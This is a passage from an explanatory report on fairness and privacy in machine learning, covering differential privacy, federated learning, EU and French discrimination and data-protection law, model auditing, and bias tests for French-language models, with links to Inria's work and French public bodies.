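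In practice, other features are usually related to the sensitive attribute, and adding noise for privacy can then make a model less fair. One of their artificial datasets can be pictured as loan applicants, with 50 people in each group. In group A, 27 have low incomes, 20 middle and 3 high. In group B, 3 have low incomes, 44 middle and 3 high. Without privacy, the model approves middle incomes only in group A, so it approves 46% of A and 6% of B. With enough noise, it approves middle incomes in both groups, so its approval rate stays at 46% for A but rises to 94% for B. In the actual experiment, the gap went from 39 points against one group to 46 points against the other.

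A dataset of German credit records gave unstable results. The dataset does not meet the condition that the same group is disadvantaged throughout, because men did better with one type of credit history and women with the other.

*Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025), from McMaster University in Canada, further supports the idea that local privacy can improve fairness. The paper proves that randomised response never increases the largest difference between groups' outcome rates in the training data. It also derives the method that reduces this difference most for two groups at a given ε. Members of the larger group report their group at random, with equal probability, while members of the smaller group report theirs truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, or 0.82 when ε = 1. On a dataset of law graduates taking the bar exam, the method nearly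 halved the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity at high values of ε.

However, the method provides little privacy at high ε and still tosses coins for the larger group. The gain at high ε comes from withholding information about group membership, which a developer could do without any privacy guarantee.

Fairer data also leads to a fairer model only under strong conditions. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove this for demographic parity when the models being compared are equally accurate, approve as many people as were approved in the data, and cannot become fairer without losing accuracy. Other fairness measures can behave differently. On the Adult dataset, using their method inside an existing procedure for equalised odds gave higher accuracy than randomised response at low ε but a larger equalised odds gap. "No disparate impact" is therefore a reasonable description of the results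 of many tests of demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it is not a general property of local differential privacy.

### Allocating things fairly when attributes are hidden

An advertiser may want to show a job offer to men and women equally often without knowing anyone's sex. Perchet and colleagues study this problem for users who arrive one at a time. For each user, the advertiser can buy information from one of several sources, which differ in price and precision, and then decides whether to include the user. The advertiser aims to maximise the total value of the users included, minus the cost of the information and a penalty for unfairness.

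Using several sources can be much better than using only the best one. Suppose half the users are men, half of each sex are suitable for the job, and the goal is demographic parity. One source reveals only whether a user is a suitable man, and another only whether a user is a suitable woman. An advertiser who relies on one source can find suitable people of only one sex, but an advertiser who chooses between the sources at random can find suitable people of both.

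The algorithm of Perchet and colleagues learns which sources to use as it runs, and adjusts a penalty for including people from each group as the selection becomes unbalanced. After *T* users, its total result falls short of the best mixed strategy's by an amount that grows at most as √*T*, so the average shortfall per user shrinks towards zero. This assumes that users arrive independently from the same population and that the advertiser knows, or can estimate, what each signal implies about value and group.

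Perchet and colleagues conclude that fairness and privacy can be reconciled. But their algorithm treats the noise in each source as fixed, and it buys more precise information about people's attributes when the gain in fairness is worth the price. How much privacy people keep therefore depends on what the sources are allowed to sell.

### Privacy and fairness in federated learning

EAGLE, the method for equalising loss gaps between clients, adds no privacy noise. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023), a study by COMETE and two universities in Pisa, combines privacy with federated learning and measures group fairness. Its method follows the rounds of FedAvg but trains several models, each for clients with similar data. Each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data, trains it further and adds noise to the new parameters before sending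 them back. The server then clusters the returned models by how similar their parameters are and averages each cluster.

Ordinary local differential privacy would make all clients hard to tell apart, including those that need different models. Galli and colleagues therefore use metric privacy, which replaces the factor e^ε with e^(ε × distance), where distance is measured between two clients' parameters. Clients with similar parameters are hard to tell apart, but the server can still separate the clusters.

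They report that the method is significantly fairer by several group measures than a single model trained by ordinary federated learning, with a fairly small trade-off between privacy and fairness. Much of the gain may come from using several models instead of one, so the comparison is not evidence that the noise itself improves fairness.

The privacy guarantee can also be weak. The client adds noise that is on average ν times as long as the change it made to the model, so ε = *p* / (ν × length of the change). For two clients whose parameters are as far apart as that change, the exponent in the privacy bound is *p*/ν. With *p* = 1,000 parameters and ν = 10, it is 100, far too high for a meaningful formal guarantee. Protection weakens as the distance between clients' parameters grows, so a client whose data differ from everyone else's is the easiest to distinguish. If such clients serve minority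 groups, the method may give those groups better predictions but less privacy.

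## From fairness measures to discrimination in French and European law

People who think a model has treated them unfairly can go to court, where a gap between groups may serve as evidence. EU and French law define discrimination in words and set no threshold above which a gap makes a model unlawful, so a judge has to decide what the gap means.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Directive 2000/43/EC, the EU's law on racial and ethnic discrimination, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of their origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives define the two forms in nearly the same way for sex and, in employment, for religion, disability,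 age and sexual orientation. France adopted these definitions in a law of 27 May 2008, which now covers more than twenty grounds, including place of residence and physical appearance.

Legast, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *Métriques d’équité en Apprentissage Automatique et droit de l’Union Européenne*, describe both direct and indirect discrimination as open to justification. This overstates how freely employers can justify direct discrimination. The directives allow it only in a few listed cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job or certain differences by age, and a more accurate prediction is not one of them. In Test-Achats (2011), for example, the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics.

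A French dispute shows what direct discrimination by software might look like. According to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026), former employees accused a start-up in Alsace of building recruitment software that screened out women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies this. If the accusation were true, the program's instructions would be the main evidence, without any need to compare hiring rates.

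Rates matter more for indirect discrimination. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female ones, so the women's rate is 0.4 times the men's. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. EU law has no such threshold, but a gap this large would probably create a presumption of discrimination, which the employer would have to rebut. Kirat and colleagues think claimants can establish this presumption more easily in Europe, because in the United States they must also identify the specific rule that causes the gap.

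Suppose the employer's software hires 50% of the men and 20% of the women because it ranks applicants by years of uninterrupted work, which counts against women who took time off to raise children. Hiring capable staff is a legitimate aim, but the employer must also show that uninterrupted work predicts performance and that no less harmful criterion would do. The defence would probably fail if ranking by total experience would find equally good staff while hiring 40% of the men and 30% of the women. It might succeed if the job required recent, continuous practice. The software's hiring rates are the same in both cases, so they are evidence of discrimination but don't establish a breach.

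Methods for fair learning may be most useful when the parties argue about necessity. An expert could train a second model with a smaller gap and show the court what the employer would have lost by using it. FairGrad, for example, removed most of the equal opportunity gap on the Adult dataset and lost about one point of accuracy, but a judge would have to decide whether such a loss was too great.

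Correcting bias by adjusting each group's scores separately can also create a legal problem, because it can mean accepting a woman and rejecting a man who had the same original score. EU law permits measures in favour of a disadvantaged group only within limits. In the Kalanke case (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for promotion. FairGrad is probably easier to defend, because it uses the sensitive attribute to train the model but doesn't need it to decide about a new applicant.

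### Which measures come closest to the legal tests

None of the four group measures matches direct discrimination, since the legal test compares people in comparable situations. Individual fairness is closer, because it also compares similar people.

Demographic parity comes closest to the first step of an indirect discrimination case, in which the claimant shows a disadvantage. Legast and colleagues note the criticisms that it doesn't separate unlawful differences from explainable ones and that enforcing it can lead to discrimination against the other group. They therefore also study conditional demographic disparity, which compares people only within categories of an explanatory attribute. In each category, the disadvantaged group should make up the same share of the people accepted as of the people rejected.

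The employer's hiring rates could arise as follows:

| Job | Men who applied | Men hired | Women who applied | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Office assistant | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Overall, the hiring rates of men and women differ by 30 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. But within each job, the employer hires men and women at the same rate, 60% for technicians and 10% for office assistants. Women make up 20% of technician applicants and 80% of office assistant applicants, among both the accepted and the rejected, so the conditional measure shows no disparity.

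This doesn't clear the employer, because splitting the figures by job would hide the discrimination if it had advertised the technician jobs mainly to men. A researcher can calculate the conditional measure for any attribute, but whether that attribute may excuse a gap is a legal question.

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity depend on a record of the right decisions. If this record consists of past hiring decisions, a model that copied them all would pass all three measures, however prejudiced the managers had been. Legast and colleagues follow the legal scholar Sandra Wachter in calling such measures "bias preserving". They think measures that compare favourable outcomes directly are closer to EU law, because the Court of Justice seeks substantive equality, which takes existing social inequalities into account. The objection is weaker when the record contains facts rather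 than opinions. Whether someone repaid a loan doesn't depend on what the bank thought of them, although the bank has this information only for people it lent to.

No metric can settle the legal question, according to this argument, because the court must still decide whom to compare, which explanations to accept, how large a gap matters and whether the aim justifies it. The answers vary from case to case. Legast and colleagues also cite a survey that counted more than 90 fairness definitions and correction methods for classification alone. Even so, they want legislation to set minimum values for fairness and accuracy, which would give developers clear guidance and make it easier for victims to sue. The proposal has some merit, since a small company cannot easily predict how a court will judge its particular case. But companies just above the minimum might stop looking for less harmful models.

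Technical standards could provide some of this guidance, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

### When nobody holds the data

Comparing groups by ethnic origin is especially hard in France because few organisations may record it. The Constitutional Council ruled on 15 November 2007 that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers therefore often use substitutes such as nationality or the parents' country of birth, which miss people whose families have been French for several generations.

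Data protection rules add a second obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, with exceptions. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A French employer can therefore check a model for unfairness to women far more easily than for unfairness to people of North African origin.

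This may partly explain why the Inria teams run so many experiments on American data, such as Adult, folktables and COMPAS. Kirat and colleagues observe that fairness research mostly assumes American conditions, including official statistics on ethnic and racial groups. A method that needs each person's race may work well on these datasets but be hard to use in France.

The EU has relaxed its rules on sensitive data to help organisations find and correct bias in AI systems. The AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, process special categories of data for this purpose. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use any of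 these systems.

Processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must control who sees the data, give no other party access, protect them with state-of-the-art privacy measures, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported in January 2026 that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to limit the permission to what is strictly necessary.

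The permission already applies, since the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and didn't postpone it. The duties of high-risk providers, which include checking their data for bias, start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 4a doesn't require anyone other than high-risk providers to look for bias.

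Article 4a also doesn't supply any data. An employer who has never asked applicants about their origin still doesn't know it, and applicants may reasonably refuse to tell a company that is deciding whether to hire them.

### Two possible uses of Inria's results

Randomised response might make people more willing to answer. Arcolezi and colleagues mention local differential privacy as a way for organisations to obtain attributes that they can't normally collect, "ignoring legal feasibility". If equal numbers of men and women apply to the employer who hires 50% of men and 20% of women, and they randomise their answers with ε = 1, the employer will have hired about 42% of those who report being men and 28% of those who report being women. The gap appears to be 14 points, but an auditor who knows the error rate can divide it by 0.46 to recover the true gap of 30 points.

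To estimate the gap as precisely as with true answers, the auditor needs about five times as many applicants at ε = 1 and over 400 times as many at ε = 0.1. Large employers might have five times as many, but hardly anyone could find 400 times as many. How people divide their privacy budget matters even more. Under the split that Arcolezi and colleagues propose, sex gets so little of the budget that an audit by sex at ε = 1 would need more than 10,000 times as many applicants.

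It is unclear whether French and EU law would allow such a survey of ethnic origin. Each randomised answer is still linked to a person and is more likely to be true than false, so it is probably still personal data. But if randomised answers are good enough to detect bias, an organisation may find it harder to show that it strictly needs the true ones.

Mangold and colleagues suggest a different use for their limit on how much privacy can change fairness. A company that can't share its model, because the model might reveal something about the people in its training data, could add noise to the model and send this private copy to an auditor. The auditor could then use the limit to work out how far the original's fairness might differ from the copy's.

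With ε = 1 and 99% probability, the limit for equal opportunity is 0.17 points on folktables and 10.4 points on CelebA. If the copy had an average gap of 3 points, the original's gap would be between about 2.8 and 3.2 points on folktables, but anywhere from 0 to 13.4 on CelebA. The audit would therefore work for a simple model trained on more than a million records but be nearly useless for one trained on 180,000.

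The auditor would also need test data that include the sensitive attribute, and would have to trust the company to copy the model it really uses. Mangold and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the data. They don't consider a company that cheats, which seems the more likely problem in a discrimination case.

Neither paper names a regulator that has used its method. Under Article 77 of the amended AI Act, authorities that enforce non-discrimination law will also be able to obtain documentation on AI systems through the market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale. The Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman for discrimination complaints, fits this description. But documents are no substitute for testing a model, so a private copy could still be useful.

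### Measuring bias in French-language models

Chatbots and other language models often make no yes-or-no decision, so there may be no approval rate to compare. Researchers instead change one detail of a text and see how the model's output changes. *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), by Aurélie Névéol, Yoann Dupont, Julien Bezançon and Karën Fort, presents a test of this kind, with 1,679 pairs of sentences covering ten types of bias. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other replaces that group with an advantaged one. An invented example is "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". If a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in clearly more than half of the pairs, it is biased towards stereotypes.

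The team translated 1,467 of the pairs from an American dataset and collected another 212 from French speakers, because some American stereotypes make little sense in France. They tested three French models and one multilingual model, all of which fill in missing words rather than write whole texts. The models favoured the stereotyped sentences in most categories.

In a later test closer to an actual use, Fanny Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*, had seven models write job application letters. French adjectives and participles often show the writer's gender, so a program could infer it from the grammar. In 52,000 French letters, masculine writers were twice as common as feminine ones, and in 2,500 Italian letters they were eight times as common. The models also tended to match the writer's gender to the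 stereotype of the occupation. Some of the imbalance may come from using the masculine as a default in French and Italian, but this wouldn't explain why it varies with the occupation.

Inria is connected to this work through Fort, who belongs to LORIA, a laboratory in Nancy that Inria shares with the CNRS and the University of Lorraine. Névéol and Ducel worked at LISN, a laboratory of the CNRS and Paris-Saclay University. The research is therefore only partly Inria's, and it developed separately from the work in Lille and Palaiseau.

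In August 2026, French media accused Google's AI search tool of racial bias because its advice varied with the nationality of the person in question, as Euronews reported in *Café pour un Français, police pour un Algérien* ("Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian", 2026). Like a pair in French CrowS-Pairs, the example changes only the group. But a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one pair of answers can't show how often the advice varies with nationality.

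Broader tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to Google. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connects the dispute with StereoTales, a study in which the company Giskard tested 23 models in ten languages. Giskard found harmful associations in all of them, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company specialises in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

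The legal position is less clear than the public reaction. French law prohibits discrimination based on membership of a nation, but a court would normally look for someone who was refused a job, a service or some other benefit. Offensive advice about Algerians may harm them without denying anyone such a benefit. If an employer or a public office relied on that advice to make a decision, a discrimination claim would be much stronger.

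### Links with public bodies

Inria takes part in French public policy on AI, but its recorded involvement mostly concerns security and privacy. In autumn 2026 it launched a research programme on the evaluation of AI with a budget of 13.5 million euros, about fifty times the grant for FaCTor, the project on fairness constraints. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a CNRS information service, says the programme aims to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex systems, and doesn't mention bias or discrimination. The programme could still fund work on bias, since a model that fails for one ethnic group isn't very reliable.

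Inria also belongs to INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which France launched on 31 January 2025. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, INESIA has no legal personality and coordinates existing bodies. Inria's partners there are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. RegalIA, an Inria project led by Benoît Rottembourg, studies how to audit the algorithms of online platforms and works directly with PEReN. This makes it the most plausible route by which Inria's methods could reach a regulator. But RegalIA is a different group from MAGNET and COMETE, and its work with PEReN is not evidence that PEReN uses those two groups' results.

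The clearest link with the data protection authority CNIL concerns privacy. In 2025 CNIL started PANAME with ANSSI, PEReN and the Inria-led research project IPoP, to build tools that test whether AI models leak personal data. IPoP also helped fund the work of Mangold and colleagues on privacy and fairness. IPoP's part in both shows that the two subjects are close, but PANAME doesn't test whether models discriminate.

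There seems to be no public record of the Inria fairness teams working with the Défenseur des droits, or of a French court relying on the teams' methods. Article 4a does not refer to their research either, although it deals with the same conflict between protecting sensitive data and using them to detect bias.
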